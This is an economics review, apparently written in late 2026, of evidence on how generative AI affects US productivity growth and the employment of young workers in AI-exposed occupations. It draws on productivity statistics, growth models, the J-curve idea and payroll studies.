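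Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, the time saved rose from 1.6% of work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The survey team estimated that the 1.6% saving corresponded to a 1.3% rise in labour productivity since ChatGPT's release, as SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports. At the same ratio, a 2.2% saving would correspond to a rise of about 1.8%, and AI would have added a little over 0.4 points to productivity growth in that year.

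Labour productivity tends to rise about 1.5 times as much as TFP because businesses add equipment, so Acemoglu's ten-year TFP forecast amounts to a gain of roughly 1.1% in labour productivity. The survey's figures imply that AI had already added more than that by early 2025. Either Acemoglu's inputs were too low or workers report time savings that don't turn into output.

There are good reasons to suspect the second. In the first METR trial, people overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more *value* they produced, the same people gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people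 METR emailed responded, so those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken ten. The researcher can truthfully report saving nine hours, but would never have spent ten hours on a dashboard. The national survey could have the same problem because it asks about the work people did with AI, not the work they would have done without it. In METR (2026), a researcher examined seven colleagues' records of using Claude Code and found an even wider range, with AI making the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. That researcher regards the figures as an upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was much lower.

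### Why savings get lost before they reach output

A consultant might need ten hours for a report, four for writing and six for interviews and meetings. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, writing becomes four times as fast, but the consultant can produce only 43% more reports because each one still takes seven hours. Checking the AI's draft takes another hour, which reduces the gain to 25%. If the consultant spends one of the two hours saved on more reports and the other chatting or reading the news, output rises by 12.5%, provided clients want more reports.

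*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured such losses in software by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopters of all three generations of tools, up to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they saved only 2.8 times as many sets of changes ("commits"), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many finished versions.

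The study attributes the pattern to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. The researchers express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Their estimate for code and human effort is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

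Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people still do the same amount of reviewing. The equal weights on code and reviewing are only for illustration, but output would have a ceiling with any weights.

The number of new apps has also risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people haven't found them yet. They also couldn't observe most of the software that companies write for internal use, where AI may be more valuable. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks.

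People can limit the gains from AI even when they aren't waiting for anyone else. In Merali's experiment, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical and writing tasks. People using them averaged about 4.35, the same as people using much weaker models, so participants were making good drafts worse. An employer that trusted the AI enough could avoid this by letting it do the whole task.

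As AI makes some work cheaper, people can end up spending a growing share of their money on services it hasn't made cheaper, such as nursing and teaching. The automated tasks' share of the economy then shrinks, and by Hulten's theorem each further improvement in them adds less to total factor productivity (TFP).

### Models in which growth accelerates

The models that predict explosive growth use most of this arithmetic but let AI take over more and more tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they require and assume that AI automates the least demanding ones first. In Cunningham's summary of their main AGI scenario, AI can do every task within 20 years and growth reaches 18% a year. The weak links disappear because machines replace the people who were slowing production, and an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and educate workers.

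Automating research adds a second source of acceleration. In a simple version of the standard theory, technology grows at the rate

g = c × R ÷ A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort, c is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Human researchers multiply slowly, which keeps growth in check. If AI does the research, better technology can pay for more AI researchers. Suppose R rises in proportion to A. With β at 0.5, each doubling of technology makes growth 41% faster, so the next doubling comes sooner. With β at 1.5, each doubling makes growth 29% slower. Automating research is therefore not enough in this simple model, because the supply of researchers must also grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Fuller models make acceleration easier by letting a richer economy build more computers as well.

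The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will take over the tasks it can't yet do, which are bottlenecks to growth. In Acemoglu's calculation, people keep doing these tasks throughout the decade, so AI gives the economy a single limited boost. In the explosive models, AI takes them over before they can hold back growth for long. The economist Charles Jones argues that bottlenecks will prevent a sudden acceleration even after AI automates much of production and research. Tom Davidson and colleagues reply with a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

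Some direct evidence comes from AI research, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling would be expected early in a fast takeoff, but it is also possible with bottlenecks. Further doublings in quick succession would be much harder to reconcile with strong bottlenecks, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration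 over the next year.

In May 2026, AI Frontiers reported no clear upturn in US patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times, two indicators of research progress outside AI companies. Both respond slowly, so they probably would not yet have shown an acceleration that began in 2026.

The most extreme forecast also deserves less weight than its prominence suggests. Epoch AI designed its model for qualitative insights, and Ege Erdil, its lead author, does not personally expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next decade. The model assumes a planner who invests whatever is best for society. Under that assumption, the ideal AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly forty times Dean's forecast of world spending on AI datacentres in 2026.

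### The productivity J-curve

A technology can also raise productivity while the statistics show a decline. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The productivity J-curve* (2021). To benefit from a major technology, businesses have to retrain people and redesign how they work. National accounts mostly leave out this investment, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J. Acemoglu makes a similar point about the need for reorganisation and training in an article that Fortune quotes, so sceptics and optimists agree on the mechanism.

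A hypothetical insurance firm has staff who work 200,000 hours a year and produce services worth $10 million, or $50 an hour. In the first year of an AI project, they spend 10% of their hours redesigning how the firm handles claims. In the second year they spend 5%, and their ordinary work is 5% more productive than at the start. By the third year the redesign is complete, and ordinary work is 15% more productive than at the start. The right-hand column values the redesign at $50 an hour, which is what the firm gave up to do it.

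| Year | Services produced | Value of redesign work | Measured output per hour | Output per hour including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | none | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| First | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $45.00 | $50.00 |
| Second | $9.98 million | $0.5 million | $49.88 | $52.38 |
| Third | $11.5 million | none | $57.50 | $57.50 |

In the first year, measured productivity falls by 10%, although nobody has become less productive. In the third year, it rises by 15%, when the true rise is 10%. Measured growth is wrong in both years, but the total is right by the end. TFP is further distorted because statisticians count the higher output from the new way of working but don't count the redesign as part of the firm's capital.

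The J-curve theory rules out some possibilities, including a very large hidden boom. Even so, it can seem to explain anything, because weak productivity could mean that businesses are still investing, and strong productivity could mean that the investment is paying off.

Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only when it rises. If the insurer spent 10% of its hours on redesign every year, its output would stay below its potential, but its growth rate would fall only in the first year. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for five years, a country's uncounted investment would have to grow by 1% of GDP each year. In the United States, it would by then reach about $1.5 trillion a year, and surveys of training and working time should detect that much effort. Hiding ten points a year would take about half of GDP by the fifth year, which is absurd. The J-curve therefore couldn't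 hide explosive growth, though it might hide an ordinary productivity boom for a while.

Experience with computers also points to modest effects. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate how much uncounted investment had accompanied computer hardware and software. With that investment included, US TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in the official figures. The correction is large, but it built up over decades. Spread over just 20 years, it would add less than 0.8 percentage points to annual growth.

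The J-curve also predicts that measured growth will recover once businesses stop increasing their spending on reorganisation, starting with those that reorganised first. If early adopters finish their redesigns and are still no more productive than similar companies that never started, the investment has failed. Anyone who attributes weak figures to the J-curve should therefore say in advance how long the dip will last. The theory also doesn't apply to all AI spending, since GDP counts datacentres and purchased software as investment from the start.

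A long dip in productivity is easier to defend on the slow-diffusion view, in which people spend years reorganising their work. If strong AGI arrives, it should by definition be as good as the best managers at redesigning a company, and much faster. Regulators, customers and owners could still delay the changes, but a shortage of people who know how to reorganise work would no longer explain weak productivity.

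## US productivity growth from 2023 to 2026

US labour productivity grew faster from 2023 to 2026 than in the 2010s. Businesses adopted generative AI over the same years, but they were also recovering from the pandemic and spending heavily on data centres, so the headline figures alone can't show what caused the faster growth.

### The official record

In autumn 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its output figures back to 2021. The table shows the revised growth rates for businesses outside farming. Quarterly rates are annualised.

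| Period | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

Hours have barely grown since 2023, so nearly all the growth in output counts as growth in productivity.

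Productivity grew at a rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since the third quarter of 2020, but growth over the full year to that quarter was 2.4%, slightly less than the 2.7% of a year earlier. Productivity also grew much faster in the third quarter than in the first in 2024 (3.4% against 1.2%) and in 2025 (4.5% against a fall of 0.1%). The Bureau seasonally adjusts its figures, but this repeated pattern suggests that the adjustment may be incomplete.

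Recent productivity growth looks like a boom compared with the unusually weak 2010s, but it is close to the average since 1947. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the last quarter of 2019, just before the pandemic, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, and 2.2% a year since 1947.

Productivity growth has been much weaker in manufacturing. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and since late 2019 it has grown by only 0.3% a year, compared with an average of 2.0% since 1987. It was just as flat before the pandemic, so AI did not cause the stagnation, but AI has not ended it.

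Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, grew much faster, rising 5.0% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is one of the less stable productivity figures, which makes it less reliable as evidence of an AI boom. The Bureau calculates these companies' output from their costs and incomes, and in autumn 2026 it cut its estimate of their 2025 productivity growth from 2.9% to 2.1%.

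### Labour's falling share of output

Workers have received little of the productivity gain. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation, and labour's share of output (workers' pay and benefits) fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Automation could lower the share of output that goes to workers' pay, because a company that replaces staff with software pays less in wages for the same output. But this share has been falling for a long time. Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, puts it at 65% in the early 1950s, and the Bureau's cost and price indexes imply that it was already between 54% and 55% in 2023.

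The same indexes imply it was about 54% in the first quarter of 2026. More than half of the drop since then came in the second quarter, when the prices of what businesses produce rose at an annualised rate of 7.0% and hourly pay rose at about 3%. More of each dollar of sales therefore went to profits and other income that isn't pay. This was an effect of inflation and would have happened whether or not companies were automating anything. The third quarter looks more like what automation would produce, because productivity rose faster than pay while prices rose only about 2%. However, this is only one quarter, and it was unusually strong.

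### Building AI and using AI

Spending on data centres, chips and software can raise national output before AI makes anyone's work more efficient. The fast-takeoff and slow-diffusion views differ on how much more people and companies produce once they use AI, which is a separate effect.

The two are hard to separate in the official figures. US national accounts have no line for AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates GDP. Researchers have to infer AI spending from broader categories that also include ordinary office computers.

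Those categories have grown quickly. Business investment rose at an annualised rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the first official estimate. Investment in computers rose 37.4% and in software 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

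Furman's figure doesn't mean that the economy would have stood still without AI, because some AI investment is spent on imports, which don't add to GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $40 million. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) made a rough adjustment for imports and found that AI-related spending still added meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports cancelled much of the gain in some quarters.

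Some AI investment also replaces other investment, because some of the workers building data centres would otherwise have been building something else. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that spending on other commercial buildings has been falling since the start of 2025, and that builders in several parts of the country can't find enough workers.

The construction boom has even less effect on productivity than on GDP. People who build data centres add to hours worked as well as to output, so if their output per hour matches the national average, GDP rises but productivity stays the same.

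An operating data centre produces a great deal with very few staff, and its output is officially counted in the information sector, along with publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. Output per worker in this sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). However, the sector's productivity has long grown unusually fast, by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010.

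The unusual part is therefore the extra 6 points, in a sector with 1.8% of the country's jobs. Output per worker there is about four times the national average, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of national output. An extra 6 points there would add a little over 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

Even that may overstate what the country gained. When a bank pays $1 million for AI services, the AI provider's output rises by $1 million. The bank's output, which statisticians measure as sales minus purchases from other companies, falls by $1 million unless AI helps it sell more or save on something else. Companies that sell AI can therefore boom before their business customers have gained anything.

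According to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), several officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, saw clearer evidence in mid-2026 of AI investment raising demand for labour and equipment than of it raising productivity.

### More equipment, harder work or better technology

Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes the effect of additional equipment, but it can still rise because people and machines are busier. If a restaurant serves 60 customers instead of 50 because its cooks and ovens are busier, its TFP rises even though its technology hasn't improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a version of TFP that also removes the estimated effect of changes in how hard businesses work their staff and equipment.

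On that measure, technology has improved only slightly faster than before. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compared three periods.

| Average annual growth | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adjusted TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour rose by a full percentage point after 2022, and adjusted TFP accounts for only about 0.2 points of that increase. Investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year to growth, nearly twice as much as before. The remainder, about half a point, comes from a more skilled and experienced workforce. Li made these calculations before the September revisions, which raised productivity growth by 0.2 points in both 2024 and 2025, so the TFP figure may turn out somewhat higher.

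Official TFP growth, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not adjust in this way, slowed as AI use spread, contributing 1.5 points to labour productivity growth in 2024 and 0.8 points in 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that AI has so far raised productivity through capital spending rather than efficiency. This slightly overstates the role of capital, whose contribution also fell in 2025, from 1.1 to 0.9 points, so the investment boom did not raise productivity growth that year through either capital or efficiency.

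AI can be useful to the businesses that have it even when TFP growth is low. If a firm spends $1 million a year on AI software and gets $1.2 million of extra output, growth accounting attributes most of the gain to capital, and only the surplus of $0.2 million appears as TFP. The calculation also treats a new data centre as productive capital from the start, even if customers take another year to find good uses for it. Finally, it leaves out some of the work of adopting AI, and this omission causes the J-curve.

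From about mid-1996, labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP, as it has in recent years, and a long period of high growth followed. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) cites this precedent as a reason for "cautious optimism". But it is only one case, and an investment boom that ends in disappointment would look the same at this stage.

### Industries that use AI most

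If AI use is raising productivity, the effect should be largest in the industries that use AI most. Several research teams have looked for this pattern and disagree, mainly because some only compare industries with each other while others also compare each industry with its own past.

Comparing industries suggests that AI has raised productivity. In *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis identifies the three sectors whose tasks AI is best able to do: information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. Their productivity has grown by 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. They account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the country's productivity gains.

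But industries more exposed to AI were often growing faster already. Soto and colleagues grouped industries by high, medium and low exposure to AI and tracked each group's productivity from before the 2008 recession. The highly exposed group tended to grow faster, but the three trends have been fairly steady over time. If AI were causing the difference, the gap in growth rates should have widened.

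Li made a similar check using the four industries where the most businesses report using AI: professional services, information, finance and education. From 2006–2019 to 2024–2025, only professional services increased its contribution to national productivity growth more than other industries did. The information industry's result may partly reflect timing, because the later period ends before most of the surge that the St. Louis Fed found.

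*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, falls between these positions. It found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup, most of which came from a small set of industries. The BEA paper found in its main model that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, but the result was less robust when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

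Another study, described on interest.co.nz, compared industries within the same US state. It reports that by 2024, an industry whose AI exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between industries) had productivity gains of 10%, along with more jobs and higher wages. But the exposed industries started to pull ahead in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The study attributes this early lead to products such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Very few businesses had such tools in 2021, so the lead more likely had another cause. For example, many of these industries could easily switch to remote work.

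Studies of individual firms avoid some of these problems because they can compare companies in the same business. ITIF's *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* summarises research by Tania Babina and co-authors, which found that when firms increased AI investment by one standard deviation more than others, their productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster between 2018 and 2024. Most of that period came before generative AI, and well-run companies may both invest in new technology early and grow quickly for other reasons.

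Managers are positive about AI's effect on productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives, more than half of whose firms had invested in AI, and found productivity gains that varied by sector. In a later article, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, they describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" and report that measured gains are smaller than those executives perceive. Workers also overestimate their own time savings.

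Goldman Sachs economists found productivity gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but "no meaningful relationship" between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, March 2026). Both findings can be true, because a large gain in a small part of the economy's work barely changes national productivity.

### Europe has the same tools

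Europe is a natural comparison because its companies can buy the same AI models as American ones. Davis found no correlation in the European Union between an industry's exposure to AI and its recent productivity growth. One possible reason is that Europeans use AI less. At the end of 2025, use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person was 3.69 times the global average in the United States, 1.85 times in the EU as a whole, 1.79 times in Germany and 2.66 times in France.

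Davis then measured how much faster productivity had grown in the more exposed industries of each major EU country, and plotted this difference against the country's use of Claude. The difference was larger in countries where people used Claude more. In Germany and Spain, which rank low in use, productivity grew slowly in exposed industries. The United States lay almost exactly on the line that the European countries formed.

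This is better evidence for an AI effect than the American figures alone, because a worldwide upswing in an industry would have raised its productivity as much in Germany as in France. But it covers only a few countries and one company's product. Davis measured use at the end of 2025 and productivity growth since early 2024, so the growth may have come first. Countries with thriving software and finance industries would probably use more AI even if it didn't raise their productivity. Davis also cautions that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

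After 2019, output per hour grew much more slowly in Britain and the euro area than in the United States. Low response rates to the Labour Force Survey make Britain's figures for hours worked unreliable, but its gap with the United States is too large for that to explain all of it.

Access to good AI models is not enough to produce American growth rates, as the slow-diffusion view predicts. However, the contrast with Europe is weak evidence of how much AI has helped the United States, because American productivity was growing faster long before generative AI existed. Europe also suffered a much worse rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and most leading AI companies are American, so their sales to Europeans count as American output.

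### Explanations that do not depend on AI

Part of the US improvement is a recovery from an earlier fall. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that businesses hired so many people around 2022 that output per hour fell. Starting from that low point makes later growth look stronger, especially in 2023 and 2024. Growth measured from late 2019 avoids this problem because it includes both the fall and the rebound, and it is still 0.8 percentage points a year above the rate of the previous business cycle.

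In the Bureau's index, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was about 5% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing by 1.5% a year after 2019. About two points of that gap had already appeared by the first quarter of 2024. AI can have had little to do with those two points, because most businesses had barely begun to use it. The other three points came later, as AI use was spreading, so the timing doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

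Slow hiring may also explain some of the productivity growth. Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, while GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026). New employees usually produce less while they learn, so a company that hires few of them has higher output per hour for a while. It can also ask more of its existing staff. Indeed Hiring Lab expects the productivity boom to stall if employers run out of spare capacity. But some employers may be hiring less because AI does part of the work, so slow hiring and AI are not entirely separate explanations.

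A change in the mix of jobs can raise average productivity even if no worker becomes more productive. Suppose an economy has 50 hours of work that produce $40 each and 50 that produce $120 each, an average of $80. If 5 of the $40 hours disappear, the average rises 2.6%, to about $82, although total output falls and each remaining hour produces the same amount as before.

Lower immigration can raise average output per hour, because many recent immigrants take jobs where output per hour is low. This explanation fits 2025 and 2026, when the government was restricting immigration and deporting workers, but it can't explain why productivity grew fastest in 2024, after a surge in immigration that should have pulled the average down.

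New businesses may also have raised productivity growth. Americans began starting companies at a much higher rate in 2020, and young firms that succeed tend to grow quickly and take workers from less productive ones. This would take a few years to affect national figures, so the timing is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Businesses were also buying much more software well before the AI boom. Software investment grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than any other type of investment. The Bureau treats this as a proxy for AI adoption, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, but three of those five years had passed before ChatGPT appeared. Much of the spending must have gone to ordinary software, including programs companies needed for remote work.

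### How much AI may already have added

The strongest argument that AI already affects national productivity starts from Davis's three AI-exposed sectors. They supplied 40% of the 2.4% annual growth in national productivity, or about one percentage point. If their productivity had grown by 1.7% a year, as it did in the rest of the economy, they would have supplied a little under half a point, and national growth would have been about 1.9%. By this estimate, AI contributed about half a point a year. Counting AI use in other industries would raise the estimate, but allowing for the three sectors' tendency to grow faster even without AI would lower it, possibly by more than half.

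Half a point is close to the 0.4 points implied by the information sector's acceleration and the 0.4 points implied by the time savings workers reported to Bick and colleagues. This agreement is suggestive, but the first two estimates partly count the same growth, because Davis's three sectors include the information sector. The third relies on workers' guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken.

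Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, make the best recent case that AI's effect on the national figures is still small. These Federal Reserve Board economists conclude that most of the rise in productivity growth came from causes that predate generative AI, and they point out that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

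Other sceptical assessments also relied on figures that have since been revised up. In August, Klein (2026) calculated in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that output per hour had risen by about 2% over the previous year, barely more than the trend from 2004 to 2019. The September revisions raised that figure to 2.3%. This makes the recent record a little better than it looked in the summer, though it doesn't overturn Klein's argument that hopes for AI have run ahead of the data.

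An AI contribution to productivity growth of between zero and half a percentage point a year fits the evidence best, and the lower half of that range fits better with the steady gap between exposed and unexposed industries. Half a point would be several times what Acemoglu's calculation implies for labour productivity and about a third of the boost that Goldman Sachs economists expect once adoption is widespread. It would also be compatible with both the fast-takeoff and slow-diffusion views, since proponents of both expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists.

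## Payroll records of young workers in AI-exposed occupations

National productivity figures cover all workers and reflect every influence on output, so they can easily hide an effect of AI on only a few kinds of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for such an effect in the payroll records of ADP's client firms. The August 2026 version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. They call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

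### How the study compares workers

The main sample is the fixed set of ADP client firms with records since January 2021. To compare with the years before the pandemic, the researchers use a smaller set of firms with records since January 2018.

By beta score, the least exposed fifth of occupations includes cleaners, construction labourers and home health aides. Nurses, shop assistants and truck drivers are in the middle. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and software developers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that tracks the same groups every month. Because these are fifths of occupations rather than workers, some are much larger than others. In the dashboard's sample, the most exposed fifth had 38% of the workers in November 2022 and the least exposed fifth had 6%.

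The researchers also compare age groups within the same occupations. If demand for accountants fell for reasons unrelated to AI, employment should fall among accountants in their forties as well as among those in their twenties. This check is useful but imperfect, because employers who expect a bad year usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts newcomers most whatever the cause.

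How the researchers handle missing job titles affects the size of the decline more than its direction. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls by 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 if they fill in missing titles from a worker's other records, and by 8% if they leave out workers without a title.

### The 19% shortfall

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the kept-pace shortfall:

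0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below

For every 1,000 young people that firms employed in exposed jobs in 2022, they now employ 890. They would employ 1,100 if those jobs had kept pace. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 existed in 2022 and the other 100 would have been added since.

The shortfall can be large even if few young people are out of work. The two most exposed groups had 57% of the sample's young workers in 2022. Suppose 5 out of every 100 young workers had taken less exposed jobs instead. Exposed employment would have fallen from 57 to 52, or 9%, and less exposed employment would have risen from 43 to 48, or 12%. The kept-pace shortfall would be 18%, even though everyone still had a job. Shifts like this probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2% while employment in the whole sample rose by 6%.

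### Why the headline went from 13% to 16% to 19%

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. Both figures came from a different method, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%. Measured the same way as the 19%, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) still reported the older 16% figure six days after the revision.

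The older method compares young workers at the same firm in the same month:

log(expected employment) = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + group-and-month effect

Here a group is one of the five exposure groups, and the last term is the result of interest. If a bank cuts its young tellers and its young cleaners by 10% each, the firm-and-month effect absorbs the whole cut. Only a larger cut among the tellers counts towards the estimate. This removes many rival explanations, such as trouble at firms that employ many young office workers. It may also remove some of AI's effect, if firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people for every kind of job.

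Results from this method have become weaker. With the sample restrictions used in August 2025, the estimated decline by June 2026 is about 5% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is less than half the original estimate and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the next fifth, the decline is 12%, about the same as before. With looser restrictions, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the change to improvements in how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones.

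The second most exposed group shows a bigger decline than the most exposed group (11% versus 7%), which counts slightly against an AI explanation. The difference may be chance, but within firms the most exposed jobs have not clearly done worst.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also reported that with the firm-level method, which allows for changes at each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that causes other than AI probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. The kept-pace measure starts in November 2022 and includes that earlier decline, so even if AI explained all of the decline from 2024 onwards, it would not explain the full 19%.

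In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that the gap has widened steadily, but not faster as AI has improved. It grew by about half a percentage point a month until July 2025 and slightly more slowly over the following 11 months.

Figures on the dashboard in October 2026 suggest the same. Since November 2022, employment of young men has shrunk by 2.5% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 2.7% a year in the least exposed fifth, a gap of 5.2 points. For young women, the gap was 5.8 points. In the latest year, the gap was only 4.2 points for men and 1.8 for women. The women's figure is low because their employment also fell in the least exposed jobs, by 3.6%. The least exposed group is small, so one year's figures may not mean much, but they show no sign of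 acceleration. A steady pace fits the gradual adoption that both views expect before strong AGI.

### Fewer hires and little change in pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI, in line with broader studies from Yale and Denmark. Employment of workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

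The gap in job growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks quickly with age. At firms with records since 2018, growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. The gap was 5 points for those aged 26 to 30 and 1 point for those aged 31 to 34, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Older workers show no consistent gap. Among software developers and customer service representatives, young workers' employment has fallen while that of workers over about 35 has grown. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed, employment trends differ little by age.

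Firms reduced young people's employment in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers leave their firms has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms were dismissing young people because of AI, that rate should have risen. Hiring has slowed for every age group, but for young workers it has slowed more in exposed jobs.

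Base pay hardly differs between more and less exposed jobs. Starting salaries for young recruits have no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. If employers want fewer young accountants, economists would normally expect the pay on offer to fall. But pay often adjusts slowly, and ADP's base-pay figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are especially important in well-paid exposed jobs.

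### Automating and complementary use

The evidence most specific to AI comes from the Anthropic Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how job growth varied with three things at once: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, how much of that use is automating, and how much is complementary. In the table, one unit is one standard deviation.

| Age | Job growth per unit of automating use | Job growth per unit of complementary use |
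|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 points (not significant) |
| 31–34 | −1.7 points (not significant) | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 points (not significant) | +2.4 points |

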